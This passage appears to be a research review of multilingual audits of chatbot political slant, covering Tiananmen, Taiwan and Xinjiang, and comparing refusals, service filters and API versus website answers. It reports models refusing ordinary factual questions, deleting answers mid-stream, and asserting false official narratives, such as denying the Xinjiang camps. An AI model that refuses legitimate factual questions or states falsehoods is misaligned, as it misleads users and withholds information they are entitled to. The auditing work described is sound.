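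Recognising a false claim is a different task from recalling a fact, and the gaps between languages can be quite different. Park and colleagues took 500 true statements from Wikidata and made four false versions of each by swapping one of the things it mentioned. They then asked five mostly small models to label the statements true or false in eight languages, which did not include Chinese. Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better on true statements in Korean than in German (88.4% against 85.4%). But on false statements, some models were up to 28 points less accurate in Korean and Japanese than in the Western languages. Llama probably answered "true" more often in Korean, regardless of the statement.

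In Lin and Blachez's audit of whether chatbots repeat false claims, DeepSeek's language gap was 20 points, smaller than the largest gap Park and colleagues found on randomly chosen facts. But DeepSeek is far more capable than Llama 3.1 8B, and the more capable Gemini 2.5 Flash did not show Llama's steep drop in Korean and Japanese, so DeepSeek's ordinary gap is probably smaller than Llama's. Giving DeepSeek neutral false claims in both languages would test this.

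### When the answer comes from a web page

A chatbot that searches the web depends less on its memory, but it has to choose between sources. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models two Wikipedia articles on the same subject, one in English and the other in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali. They asked each question in both languages, using questions about recent facts that the models couldn't answer without the articles.

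When the English article merely lacked the fact, the five larger commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, found it in the other article about equally often in both languages. For the three small open models, the rates differed by 12 to 18 points between languages.

Ki and colleagues then altered the English article so that it contradicted the other one on a detail such as a date, number or name. All eight models now tended to follow the article in the language of the question. On average, they gave the non-English article's version 55.7 percentage points more often when asked in that article's language than when asked in English. The preference remained when the researchers swapped the true and false versions. In that test the gap was 56.1 points for GPT-5.5 and 50.1 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the Chinese model was no more prone than the American one to favour the article in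 the question's language.

A chatbot's answers could therefore differ by language even if its search returned the same English and Chinese pages each time. The effect may be weaker for famous events, because a model may have already learned enough about them to discount one of the pages, and Ki and colleagues deliberately excluded facts that the models had already learned. Still, auditors who leave web search on should expect much larger ordinary gaps wherever the English and Chinese sources disagree.

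### Political questionnaires measure positions

Three 2026 studies tested models on political questions in several languages. They measured positions rather than factual accuracy. Whether Switzerland should adopt a particular law has no correct answer, so a model that changes its answer between languages has not necessarily stated anything false. The studies are still useful here because they show how much political answers can vary when nobody suspects a government of interfering.

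In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) asked models to vote yes or no in 48 Swiss referendums, using the official summaries in German, French, Italian and Romansh, which has about 60,000 regular speakers. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 47 of the 48 votes (97.9%), Claude Opus 4.6 on 93.8%, DeepSeek V3.2 on 81.2%, Llama 4 Maverick on 58.3% and Mistral Large on 50.0%.

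These percentages can overstate the consistency of a model that nearly always votes the same way. Grok 4.20 scored 83.3%, but it voted yes on only 6% to 17% of the referendums, depending on the language. At those rates, its answers in all four languages would match about 61% of the time even if they were unrelated. For GPT-5.4, which split its votes almost evenly, the equivalent figure is about 13%, so chance explains much less of its consistency.

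Refusals also varied between languages. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to vote on 98% of the short German summaries but only 54% of the Romansh ones. Google may well have trained it to stay out of elections, but it's hard to see why the company would want a stricter rule in German. A large gap in refusals can therefore come from a general rule that works unevenly across languages.

In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) tested five models in English, Spanish and French with the Political Compass, a 62-item questionnaire that places people on an economic axis and a social one. Four or five of the ten pairwise rankings of the models reversed between English and Spanish or French, depending on the language and the axis. Some reversals mean little because the models were almost tied. GPT-4o and Mistral Large, for example,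 were only 0.064 points apart on the social axis in English.

In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) ran the same questionnaire in 14 languages on eight Gemma and Qwen models. They sampled 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer format and other settings. Language often shifted the scores by about 0.5 to 0.8 points on a scale from −10 to +10. When they told a model to play a left-libertarian, its answers usually stayed closer to the left-libertarian corner of the political compass than to the opposite corner, whatever the language. They therefore treat language as a measurement factor, like the order of the answer options, and don't take these shifts as evidence that a model has separate politics in each language.

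Not every study finds much variation between languages. Weeber and colleagues, cited by Levy Yeyati and colleagues, found very few significant differences across five Western European languages. Those languages share an alphabet and have plenty of training text, so the result may not hold for English and Chinese.

### Chance, wording and language

A difference between a Chinese answer and an English one can come from random sampling, the wording of the questions, or the language itself. Repeating a question in the same words measures the random variation. In Park and colleagues' test, the standard deviation of accuracy between runs was at most 0.2 percentage points, compared with a language gap of 28 points. But accuracy was averaged over hundreds of statements, and individual answers can be less stable. Levy Yeyati and colleagues ran their questionnaire four times. Every language shift that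 didn't depend on a handful of items was more than twice its standard deviation across the runs.

Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the randomness from a model's answers but doesn't make the model more certain. Debevc and colleagues found that at low temperatures, the uncertainty showed up instead as greater sensitivity to small changes in the prompt. Barmettler used a temperature of zero and one run per question. If Mistral was close to evenly split on a referendum, a trivial difference between the German and French texts could have flipped its vote, and his data can't show how often this happened.

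To test the effect of wording, Levy Yeyati and colleagues gave the models two more versions of the questionnaire. One used new machine translations into Spanish and French. For the other, they reworded the questions in all three languages by translating them into German and back. The table shows how far each model's economic score in Spanish was from its score in English. A positive number means the model scored further right in Spanish.

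| Model | Official versions | New Spanish translation | Both languages reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +2.13 | +2.66 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o | −0.06 | −0.63 | −1.91 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.09 | +0.25 | −1.03 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.00 | +0.59 | −1.47 |
| Mistral Large | −1.72 | −1.19 | −1.56 |

The new translation changed these gaps only modestly, but rewording the questions in both languages removed GPT-3.5's gap and created one for Qwen-2.5. Much of this change came from rewording the English questions, which moved four models' economic scores 0.9 to 2.5 points to the right and so made their Spanish scores look more left-wing by comparison. Checking only the Spanish translation would not have revealed this.

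An auditor of factual slant can separate these effects by writing several versions of each question in each language and asking each version more than once. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) similarly samples 20 answers for each fact with randomly varied prompts, then compares the distribution of answers between languages.

Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot about Tiananmen in three English and three Chinese wordings, 100 times each. The chatbot mentions the killings in 90%, 84% and 87% of the English answers and in 66%, 58% and 62% of the Chinese ones. Each figure has a standard error of between 3 and 5 points, so chance could explain most of the spread within each language. Neither chance nor wording effects of the size seen here could explain the 25-point difference between the two averages.

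Language alone still may not explain the 25 points, because all three Chinese wordings may share a loaded term. Levy Yeyati and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own results.

### Which gaps are larger than ordinary?

No single threshold separates an ordinary gap from a suspicious one. When a model answers from memory, a gap of 20 or 30 points between English and Chinese is unremarkable if the facts are fairly obscure. The ordinary gap should be a good deal smaller for an event as famous as the Tiananmen killings, but it is unclear how much smaller, because neither *ECLeKTic* nor Diskind and colleagues' test was designed to measure recall of world-famous events. The safest comparison is with the same model's answers, under the same settings, to questions about similarly famous events. The control questions in a difference-in-differences calculation provide that comparison.

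The direction of the gap is also informative. Models tend to be most accurate about a fact in the language in which people write about it most. On Chinese history, an unslanted model might be expected to do better in Chinese than in English, or at least to lose less accuracy in Chinese than it does on foreign subjects. If a model answers well in Chinese about the Tang dynasty and Gwangju but fails on June 1989, the reason isn't poor Chinese, though it could still be censored training text.

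Ordinary forgetting mostly produces wrong names and dates across many subjects, and doesn't usually produce the same official phrase every time. An auditor can also ask the chatbot to work through the Chinese question in English before answering. If the missing fact then appears, the model had already learned it. But this doesn't show why the first answer omitted it, because working in English might also get around a refusal that the developer trained only in Chinese.

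Some audits have no adequate existing factual baseline. The recall benchmarks mark short answers right or wrong, so they don't measure how often a long Chinese answer would leave out an important but uncontroversial detail. They also don't cover Uyghur or Tibetan, where training text is scarce and a model may do badly on almost any subject. An audit in either language would have to establish how well the chatbot handles everyday facts before treating its answers on Xinjiang or Tibet as evidence of slant.

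## What do Chinese models say about Tiananmen, Taiwan and Xinjiang?

Poor recall is unlikely to explain much of a leading chatbot's errors about Tiananmen, Taiwan and Xinjiang in Mandarin or English, because all three topics are so well known. It is harder to decide what a correct answer must contain, because each topic combines well-documented facts with questions still in dispute.

### Tiananmen

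On the night of 3 June 1989, Chinese troops forced their way into central Beijing to end seven weeks of student-led protests, and by the next morning they had shot dead many unarmed people. The death toll is still disputed. The government said at the time that 200 to 300 people had died, including soldiers. The Tiananmen Mothers, a group of victims' relatives, have since identified more than 200 of the dead by name. A British diplomatic cable written the day after the killings put the toll at 10,000 or more, and many other estimates range from several hundred to a few thousand. Most of the killing took place on the avenues leading to the square, and witnesses disagree about whether anyone died in the square itself. A chatbot could therefore say, perhaps correctly, that nobody died in Tiananmen Square without mentioning the massacre.

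Chinese consumer chatbots tend to avoid the subject. In Li's test, DeepSeek withdrew its answers in both languages. The Diplomat (2025) asked DeepSeek five questions about China in English and Chinese at about the same time, and got similar results in both. When Reporters Without Borders asked DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen about the Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo, who had joined the 1989 protests, none gave any information. The stock reply included "I'm not able to answer this question for the time being". When the group asked for a list of Chinese Nobel laureates, DeepSeek named several scientists, but the answer disappeared as soon as it reached "Liu".

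Models behave differently when nobody puts a service filter in front of them. The main experiments in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* used small models with published weights. The English test had 32 questions on eight sensitive topics, including Tiananmen and Xinjiang, with four versions of each ranging from neutral to provocative. The Chinese test had 16 questions, because it used only the two harshest versions. Two people independently classified the Chinese answers of four models:

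| Model | Developer | Party framing | Accurate | Wrong facts | Evasive | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alibaba | 94% | 3% | 22% | 12% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | DeepSeek | 78% | 0% | 34% | 41% | 0% |
| GLM-4-9B | Zhipu | 0% | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% |
| Phi-4-mini | Microsoft | 9% | 34% | 19% | 59% | 0% |

The rows can add up to more than 100% because one answer could fall into several categories. The two raters agreed well on party framing (0.79 out of 1) but much less on evasion (0.40). The DeepSeek model is a small one trained on the full R1's output, so its results may not hold for the chatbot most people use.

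The raters read 128 answers, but four models answering 16 questions produce only 64. The other 64 appear to come from the same models and questions after a change to the models' internals that should have had no effect and had none, so the sample is effectively smaller than 128. Qwen's 94% therefore means that it used party framing on about 15 of 16 questions. With so few questions, its rate on similar ones could plausibly be anywhere from about 70%, which would still be a strong tilt, to almost 100%.

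Zhipu's GLM-4 gave far more accurate Chinese answers than Microsoft's model. Another Zhipu model, GLM-Z1, answered all 32 questions in English but refused three or four of the 16 in Chinese (the paper gives both figures). An LLM judge rated the Chinese answers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure propaganda). The answers GLM-Z1 did give averaged 3.75, compared with 1.08 for GLM-4.

The English set included the provocative questions too, so milder wording doesn't explain why GLM-Z1 refused only in Chinese. Other gaps between languages in the paper are less certain. Qwen3-8B refused four questions in each language, which is 12.5% of the 32 English questions and 25% of the 16 Chinese ones. If all four English refusals were on the provocative half of the questions, the rate on comparable questions would be 25% in both languages.

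The English questions also had controls. The control for Tiananmen was the Ohio National Guard's shooting of four students at Kent State University in 1970. All nine models scored about 1 on the controls, so they don't take the government's side whenever soldiers shoot protesters. But the controls were only in English, so the experiment can't show whether the models become more deferential to every government when they write in Chinese.

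Counting refusals would miss most of what newer Qwen models do. Qwen3-8B, from April 2025, refused a quarter of the Chinese questions and scored 4.83 out of 5 for party framing on the rest. Two Qwen3.5 models from February 2026 refused none and scored 5, though the judge rated two of one model's 16 answers, both short scripted replies, as close to refusals. The scores are probably too high, because the judge tends to find party framing where people don't. In a related test, it labelled 43 answers as evasive in the party's interest, and a human rater agreed on only 14. This bias makes the exact scores doubtful, but it wouldn't easily explain why the Western controls scored so low.

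In October 2026, CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reported a similar result from research on Qwen. The model didn't acknowledge the violent suppression of the Tiananmen protests or of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong.

### Taiwan

Taiwan has had a separate government since 1949, when the Communist Party won the civil war on the mainland and the Nationalists moved their government to the island (Global Voices, *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system*, 2025). The People's Republic of China has never governed Taiwan, which elects its own president and has its own army, currency and constitution.

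Taiwan's legal status is disputed. Beijing insists that Taiwan belongs to China. About a dozen countries recognise the Republic of China, as Taiwan's government calls the state, while most others, including the United States, deal with Taiwan without formally recognising it. A chatbot that calls Taiwan part of China takes one side in that dispute, but one that denies Taiwan has a president makes a factual error.

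Lin and Sadeghi (2025), in *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit*, tested five Chinese chatbots in English and Mandarin. The audit used ten false claims from state-affiliated Chinese media, according to The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models*. The chatbots repeated or failed to correct the claims 60% of the time. Their answers included the statements that "Taiwan is a part of China" and that there is "no such thing as a 'Taiwanese President'".

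A more surprising result comes from Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*. Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, put ten questions to 17 models in English and in Traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan. Some questions ask for facts, such as Taiwan's capital or the name of its president, and others concern its status ("Is Taiwan a country?"). An answer passed only if it acknowledged the sovereignty and self-government of the Republic of China and avoided a list of Beijing's phrases, such as "inalienable part" of China. The six Chinese models passed this many of the ten questions:

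| Model | Passed in Chinese | Passed in English |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 3 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 1 |
| MiniMax M2 | 5 | 6 |
| Qwen3 Max | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the six did worse in English, the opposite of what most audits have found. (Ko counts 15 of the 17 models as inconsistent between languages, but the published scores show 12. Llama 3.3, Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1 got the same result on every question in both languages.)

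Some failures were blatant. Qwen3 Max described Taiwan as "a provincial-level administrative region of the People's Republic of China". DeepSeek R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and that reasoning included the sentence "Taiwan has been an inseparable part of China's territory since ancient times". Qwen3 Max's API also returned errors instead of answers to some questions, including one that asked only for the date of Taiwan's National Day.

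In the abstract, Ko interprets the worse English scores as a sign of "intentional optimization" aimed at readers abroad, but later in the paper calls this hypothesis speculative. Ko reasons that if the slant came from censored Chinese training text, the Chinese answers should be worse than the English ones.

Taiwan's status can also come up when nobody asks about it. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, reports tests by the evaluation company Vals AI in which models did routine tasks that only touched on politics. Some models, including OpenAI's newest image model, inserted official Chinese terminology implying that Taiwan belongs to China. A user is much less likely to notice this than a refusal.

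### Xinjiang

From about 2017, the Chinese authorities held very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims without trial in camps in Xinjiang. Outside researchers commonly estimate that a million or more people were held, based on leaked documents, satellite images and testimony from former detainees. China first denied that the camps existed, then described them as vocational training centres, and in late 2019 said that all the trainees had graduated.

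Outside China, the main dispute about Xinjiang is over how to describe China's actions legally. The US government declared in January 2021 that China was committing genocide. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that China's actions may amount to crimes against humanity, and did not use the word genocide. No international court has ruled. An answer key should therefore require answers to mention the mass detention without trial, but leave the legal label open. Under a key that required the word "genocide", an accurate summary of the UN's findings would be marked wrong.

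The Chinese chatbots that Reporters Without Borders tested fell far short of even the looser standard. Qwen called reports of concentration camps "baseless speculation" and described the places as "education and vocational training centres", much as DeepSeek's Chinese answer did in Li's test. Ernie attributed the investigations to "forces hostile against China". These answers are false about whether the camps existed, which has little to do with the legal dispute. Euronews (2026) reported that Pan and Xu also got refusals, deflections or government talking points from Chinese models on ethnic minorities.

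DeepSeek's more recent models can produce the same denial. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that researchers at CTGT, an American AI company, asked one of DeepSeek's open models about the Uyghur camps, and it answered that there was no evidence they existed. CTGT's own model, trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's V4 Flash, answered the same question by saying that evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". The DeepSeek answer is false regardless of who reported it, but CTGT sells customised models and so has an interest in showing that this kind of training can remove the slant.

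Xinjiang is also harder to score than Tiananmen. When one person and three LLM judges classified the same answers for *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, they agreed almost perfectly on Tiananmen but often split two or three ways on Uyghur questions. A chatbot usually either mentions the killings of 1989 or doesn't, but on Xinjiang it can mention "allegations" of detention, give China's denial equal space and never say which has better support. One rater might call that partly factual and another might call it evasion.

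### Is the official line stronger in Chinese?

Audits with more questions on a wider range of topics give a better idea of the general pattern. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US Commerce Department, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with such narratives in 12% of its Chinese answers and 5% of its English ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

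iHLS, a security news site, wrote that DeepSeek's behaviour in the same evaluation "remained consistent" across the two languages. It's true that party narratives appeared in both, but they appeared more than twice as often in Chinese. A reader of that summary would have missed the language gap entirely.

The gap was wider in Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. CAISI found that it agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, with minimal agreement in Spanish and Arabic. In Chinese it was about as censored as DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model the agency had tested. CAISI warns against directly comparing scores from the two evaluations because it added questions after its DeepSeek report, but languages can still be compared within each evaluation.

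CAISI has a national interest in the outcome. The US government's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary announced the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates". This interest could have affected which narratives CAISI tested, and so how badly Chinese models scored against American ones. It's harder to see how it would make the same model score worse in Chinese than in English.

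CAISI's later work is less useful here. CAISI (2026) covers only the capabilities and cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and UK AISI / CAISI (2026) focuses on the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.

China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) describes a similar result from SpeechMap.ai, a project that tracks what chatbots will discuss. SpeechMap.ai put 50 sensitive questions to several Chinese models in English, Chinese and Finnish, with Finnish as a control. The models' answers leaned more strongly towards the state's position in Chinese than in the other two languages.

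The most recent evidence comes from Ozerov, whose October 2026 tests included Kimi K3, Qwen3.8 Max, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3. Vals AI asked hundreds of sensitive questions about China in English, Russian, Spanish, and Simplified and Traditional Chinese. Most models, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese (the mainland's script) than in English, but the gap was much larger for the Chinese models.

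However, not all Chinese models repeat the Chinese government's positions. When Vals AI asked GLM-5.3 Flash in English whether China violates human rights, the model's answer began "Yes" and called the violations "extensively documented". DeepSeek's latest model still refuses many political questions, but Ozerov found that the other recent Chinese models rarely do. They often endorse official positions instead, much as the small Qwen3.5 models did in the earlier experiments.

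### Why the audits disagree

Most of these results suggest that the models follow the official line more closely in Chinese, as did the tests by CEIAS and by Lin and Blachez. Reporters Without Borders found almost no difference between languages, and Ko found that the models followed the line less closely in Chinese. Either result may be right, but both depend heavily on the testers' methods.

Reporters Without Borders used consumer chatbots, with test accounts set to New York. On these services, a filter can replace answers in every language with the same stock refusal. CAISI's evaluators could run DeepSeek's published weights themselves, and Ko used OpenRouter, a service that passes questions on to models hosted by various companies. The access channel could therefore explain why Reporters Without Borders got matching refusals, but not why it also got matching propaganda, since a model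 had to write those answers.

The group's way of comparing answers may explain more. It called the answers almost identical because all were refusals or followed Beijing's line, and it gave no count of how many matched. If an English answer repeated one party talking point and the Chinese answer repeated four, a reader might reasonably call them the same because both follow Beijing's line. CAISI's score counts the talking points, so it would record a large gap.

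Testers also used different versions of the models. Reporters Without Borders tested DeepSeek V3 and CAISI tested R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, while Ko lists only "DeepSeek Chat", a name the company has used for several successive models. Audits of two versions from one developer can easily conflict, given how differently GLM-4 and GLM-Z1 answered in Chinese. But version differences don't explain the reversal in Ko's test, where the same DeepSeek model did better in Chinese than in English.

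Taiwan may be a special case. Beijing wants June 1989 forgotten, but it wants the rest of the world to accept its claim to Taiwan. A developer complying with both wishes might train a model to assert the claim in every language. Kimi's results would fit this. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with far more party talking points in Chinese on CAISI's broad question set, whereas Kimi K2.5 failed nearly all of Ko's Taiwan questions in both languages. The comparison is only suggestive, because the models and scoring systems differ. A language gap also has little room to appear when a model fails eight or nine questions out of ten.

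A simpler explanation for Ko's reversal is that ten questions are too few. For Qwen 2.5 and Kimi K2.5, the net difference between languages is one question. Three results changed for each model, two in favour of Chinese and one in favour of English.

DeepSeek Chat is the only model whose gap Ko reports as statistically significant. It passed four questions in Chinese that it failed in English, and none the other way round. Ko used McNemar's test, which uses only the questions whose result changed, and got p = 0.046, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. But that version of the test relies on an approximation that is unreliable with only four changes. If language made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, so all four would go the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. This exact result isn't significant, even before allowing for DeepSeek Chat having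 the largest gap of the 17 models.

Results from small question sets can change a lot when testers add more questions. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* compares how often 46 models censored questions about China and matching questions about Western countries. Moonshot's Kimi K2 censored the Chinese topics 88 percentage points more often when tested with eight questions of each kind, but 9 points more often with 32. The difference for one version of DeepSeek V3 went from 75 points to −3, and for Baidu's Ernie it went from −50 to 74. With eight questions of each kind, one changed answer moves the result by 12.5 points.

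The choice of script may also have favoured the Chinese answers in Ko's test. Text in Traditional Chinese comes mostly from Taiwan and Hong Kong, so a question in that script may steer a model towards Taiwanese sources or suggest that the user is Taiwanese. Ozerov found slightly more pro-China answers in Simplified than in Traditional Chinese, and the effect was much stronger with multiple-choice questions. A difference that small is unlikely to reverse a large gap, but it could easily change one answer in ten. In *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) put 1,200 questions to DeepSeek R1 and an OpenAI model in Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese and English, so their design can separate the effect of script from that of language.

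The scoring rules of both Ko and Vals AI have a political viewpoint built in. Ko requires an answer to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty, so a neutral statement that its status is disputed may fail. Ozerov counts an answer as leaning towards China if it describes the Chinese government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective", which could include accurate praise. Such rules are legitimate for measuring political alignment but less suitable for measuring factual slant, because a model can lose points without getting a fact wrong or leaving one out.

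A one-sided rule applies to the answers in both languages, so it can create a language gap only if models write differently in each. Ko's list of forbidden phrases includes "One China principle", which is hard to avoid when explaining relations between Taiwan and China. Taken literally, the rule would fail an answer that said Beijing invokes the principle and Taiwan's government rejects it. If DeepSeek's English answers quoted Beijing's position more often to explain it, they would score worse despite being more informative. GPT-5.2 passed every question in both languages, so it was evidently possible to satisfy the rule. Ko has published all the answers, so anyone could check this explanation by rescoring them with a rule that distinguishes reporting Beijing's claim from endorsing it.

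## Do answers change with the app, the host or the country?

Audits of "DeepSeek" have used different access channels, so they may have tested the same weights with different software around them. This makes the audits harder to compare, but it also helps an auditor work out where a slant comes from.

### What lies between the question and the model

Running a private copy of published weights is the closest an outsider can get to testing the model by itself, so a slant that remains there is in the weights. The auditor still has choices to make, because the software that runs the model wraps each question in a template, sets the temperature and may add its own system prompt.

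DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion weights, which take up roughly 670 gigabytes at one byte each, far more than an ordinary computer can hold. So people who say they run DeepSeek at home usually have a much smaller model or a compressed copy, which stores each weight less precisely. Compression usually changes answers only slightly, though it could make a model refuse a question it was already close to refusing.

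A company that hosts another developer's model decides how much to compress the weights, and it can add its own instructions and moderation rules. A developer running its own API can add a filter or replace the model behind a name without telling anyone. A website or app usually adds the most software around the model, and it may switch between models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, the system picked a faster or slower model for each question.

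A company can also serve a different model from the one it names, perhaps to save money. If it does this for every question, an auditor with a private copy of the named model can detect the swap by repeatedly sending neutral questions to both the copy and the company's service and comparing the answers. This check fails if the company switches models only when a question looks sensitive, which would matter most in an audit of slant. Auditors have no private copy of a proprietary model, so they can only repeat the same control questions at intervals and watch for sudden changes.

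Each comparison between channels tests a different part of the system.

| Comparison | What it mainly tests | What else could cause a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Text sent to the browser and text left on the screen | The filter on answers | Very little, since both come from one request |
| Website with search on and off | Search results and any filter on them | Chance variation between runs |
| Website and the developer's API | System prompt, search and website filters, all together | Model version, temperature |
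| Developer's API and a private copy | Filters and instructions on the API | Model version, compression, temperature |
| Another company's host and a private copy | The host's rules and instructions | Model version, compression, temperature |
| One account used from two countries | Rules triggered by network location | Local search results, updates between tests |

### What five Chinese services send and then withhold

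Ablove and colleagues made the first of these comparisons on the websites of five Chinese services. They decrypted the traffic and compared it with what stayed on the screen.

With help from three experts on Chinese censorship, the researchers wrote 80 questions likely to trigger it, each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. They asked each service all 240 versions five times between 9 and 16 March 2025, with web search enabled and a new chat for every question. The table shows the share of the 80 questions that each service blocked at least once.

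| Service | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 74% | 76% | 83% |
| Kimi | 46% | 49% | 51% |
| DeepSeek | 35% | 38% | 38% |
| Qwen | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 4% | 6% | 8% |

The choice of questions inflates these rates, but they can still be compared between languages. Every service blocked more questions in Chinese. The gap between English and Simplified Chinese was only two or three points for all the services except Qwen. CAISI found a much wider gap in what Kimi's model wrote, although it used a different measure and tested a later version. The filters may vary less between languages than the models do.

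Overall blocking rates can be similar across languages even when the blocked questions differ, so an auditor who compared only the rates would miss the difference. Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao each rejected exactly the same questions in both Chinese scripts before the model began to answer, but a largely different set in English. Qwen rejected two of the three questions about disputed sovereignty in English, yet usually answered both in full in Chinese.

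The rates also depend on how many times the auditor asks each question. DeepSeek blocked 37% of the 240 versions at least once, but only 230 of the 1,200 requests, or 19%. The figures for Baidu-Chat are 78% and 42%. An audit that asked each question once would have found about half the blocking rate in the table.

Whether a filter checks the question or the answer explains much of this. A question filter checks the same text in every run, and on four of the five services it made the same decisions in all five runs. Qwen's 165 question blocks, for example, came from 33 versions, each blocked five times. An answer filter checks text that changes from run to run. Of the 349 cases in which a service blocked its answer to a particular version at least once, it did so in all five runs in only 29.

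This inconsistency can easily produce a false language gap. Suppose a filter removes the answer to a question 40% of the time in both Chinese and English. An auditor who asks once in each language will find the answer removed in only one of them 48% of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6).

Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek and Kimi also blocked some requests after the web search had finished but before sending any part of an answer. Kimi did so 121 times. DeepSeek gave an unblocked answer to only 22% of requests when it completed a search, compared with 88% when it skipped one. Searching may not have caused the blocks, because DeepSeek controlled when to search and may have searched more often for awkward questions. Still, an auditor who compares a website with search to an API without it could easily attribute a difference in answers to the wrong part of the system.

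The most useful finding for an audit of slant is that a lot of text reached the user's machine before the block. When DeepSeek and Qwen cut an answer off, they had already sent, on average, nearly as much text as in a normal answer. Baidu-Chat sent the entire answer but displayed only part of it, sometimes no more than a word or two. Asked "Who is the leader of China?", Qwen wrote an unremarkable reply naming Xi Jinping, but the user got a content security warning. In cases like this, the answer is missing because a filter removed it, not because the model didn't know it or was trained to refuse.

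### Telling a filter from a refusal

An auditor who cannot see the network traffic has to guess from the screen why a chatbot refused. Noels and colleagues would attribute a fixed refusal to moderation rules outside the model, but the traffic shows that this can be wrong. DeepSeek gave the same two-sentence reply to some questions, saying that it could not answer and was designed to be "helpful and harmless". This reply appeared 36 times, and the server sent it like any other finished answer, with no sign of a block. Ablove and colleagues attribute it to the model's training.

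Testers can make the opposite mistake with Doubao. When its filter interrupts an answer, the refusal appears as ordinary text, so the model seems to have switched from answering to refusing. The only sign of the filter is a brief pop-up suggesting a new subject.

How consistently a refusal appears may be a better clue to its source than its wording. Filters on questions were almost perfectly consistent, whereas the fixed refusals that Ablove and colleagues traced to training appeared in three runs out of five on average. An auditor who gets the same refusal 20 times out of 20 has some reason to suspect a filter on the question, though a heavily trained model could refuse just as consistently.

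The models' own slant was also inconsistent. Ablove and colleagues asked Qwen five times in Simplified Chinese why Qin Gang, China's former foreign minister, had been dismissed, and no filter acted on any of the answers. In one run, Qwen claimed that he had not been dismissed and that his departure was a "normal cadre rotation exchange". In the other four, it mentioned the reports of an extramarital affair.

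All five services have since changed their models, but answers were still disappearing well over a year later. For *The answers that disappear* (2026), AIthropology Lab put six questions about feminism in China to nine models, four of them Chinese, in Spanish and Chinese on the night of 17 November 2026. Asked in Spanish whether Weibo and other Chinese platforms delete feminist posts or accounts, DeepSeek found 29 search results, opened five pages and began summarising them. It correctly noted that China's internet regulator targets the promotion of "extreme feminism" in its clean-up campaigns. Then a line suggesting another subject replaced all of this.

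This was a small test on one topic and one night, so it can't show how often the filter removes text. The text that vanished was DeepSeek's visible reasoning, and nobody knows what the finished answer would have said. But the test does show that the filter acted on Spanish text, which Ablove and colleagues did not test.

### Does a website give more cautious answers than the API?

Western companies also put software around their models. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues compared the API and the website for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Dual Standards* (2026). They sent the same 100 English statements to each model through both channels from California during one week in October 2025, collecting 400 answers.

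The statements covered religion, politics, sexuality, hate speech and other offensive subjects. Some were factual questions, including one about what happened in Tiananmen Square, but others were expressions of hatred or requests for help with violence. An answer counted as moderated if it seemed restricted or filtered, so the results measure caution more than factual slant.

Two of the researchers rated the pairs of answers together, and two LLM judges rated them separately. The table shows in how many of the 100 pairs the researchers and each LLM judge found one answer more moderated than the other. In the remaining pairs, the two answers were equally moderated or neither was.

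| Judge | Gemini: API more | Gemini: website more | ChatGPT: API more | ChatGPT: website more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 18 | 13 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 | 42 | 5 | 78 |

Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that the websites are consistently more restrictive. All three rows lean that way, but only Claude's result is convincing. The human raters saw a difference in just ten Gemini pairs and four ChatGPT pairs. If neither channel were more cautious, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as GPT-4o's 18 to 9 about 12% of the time, and one at least as uneven as Gemini's 18 to 13 nearly half the time.

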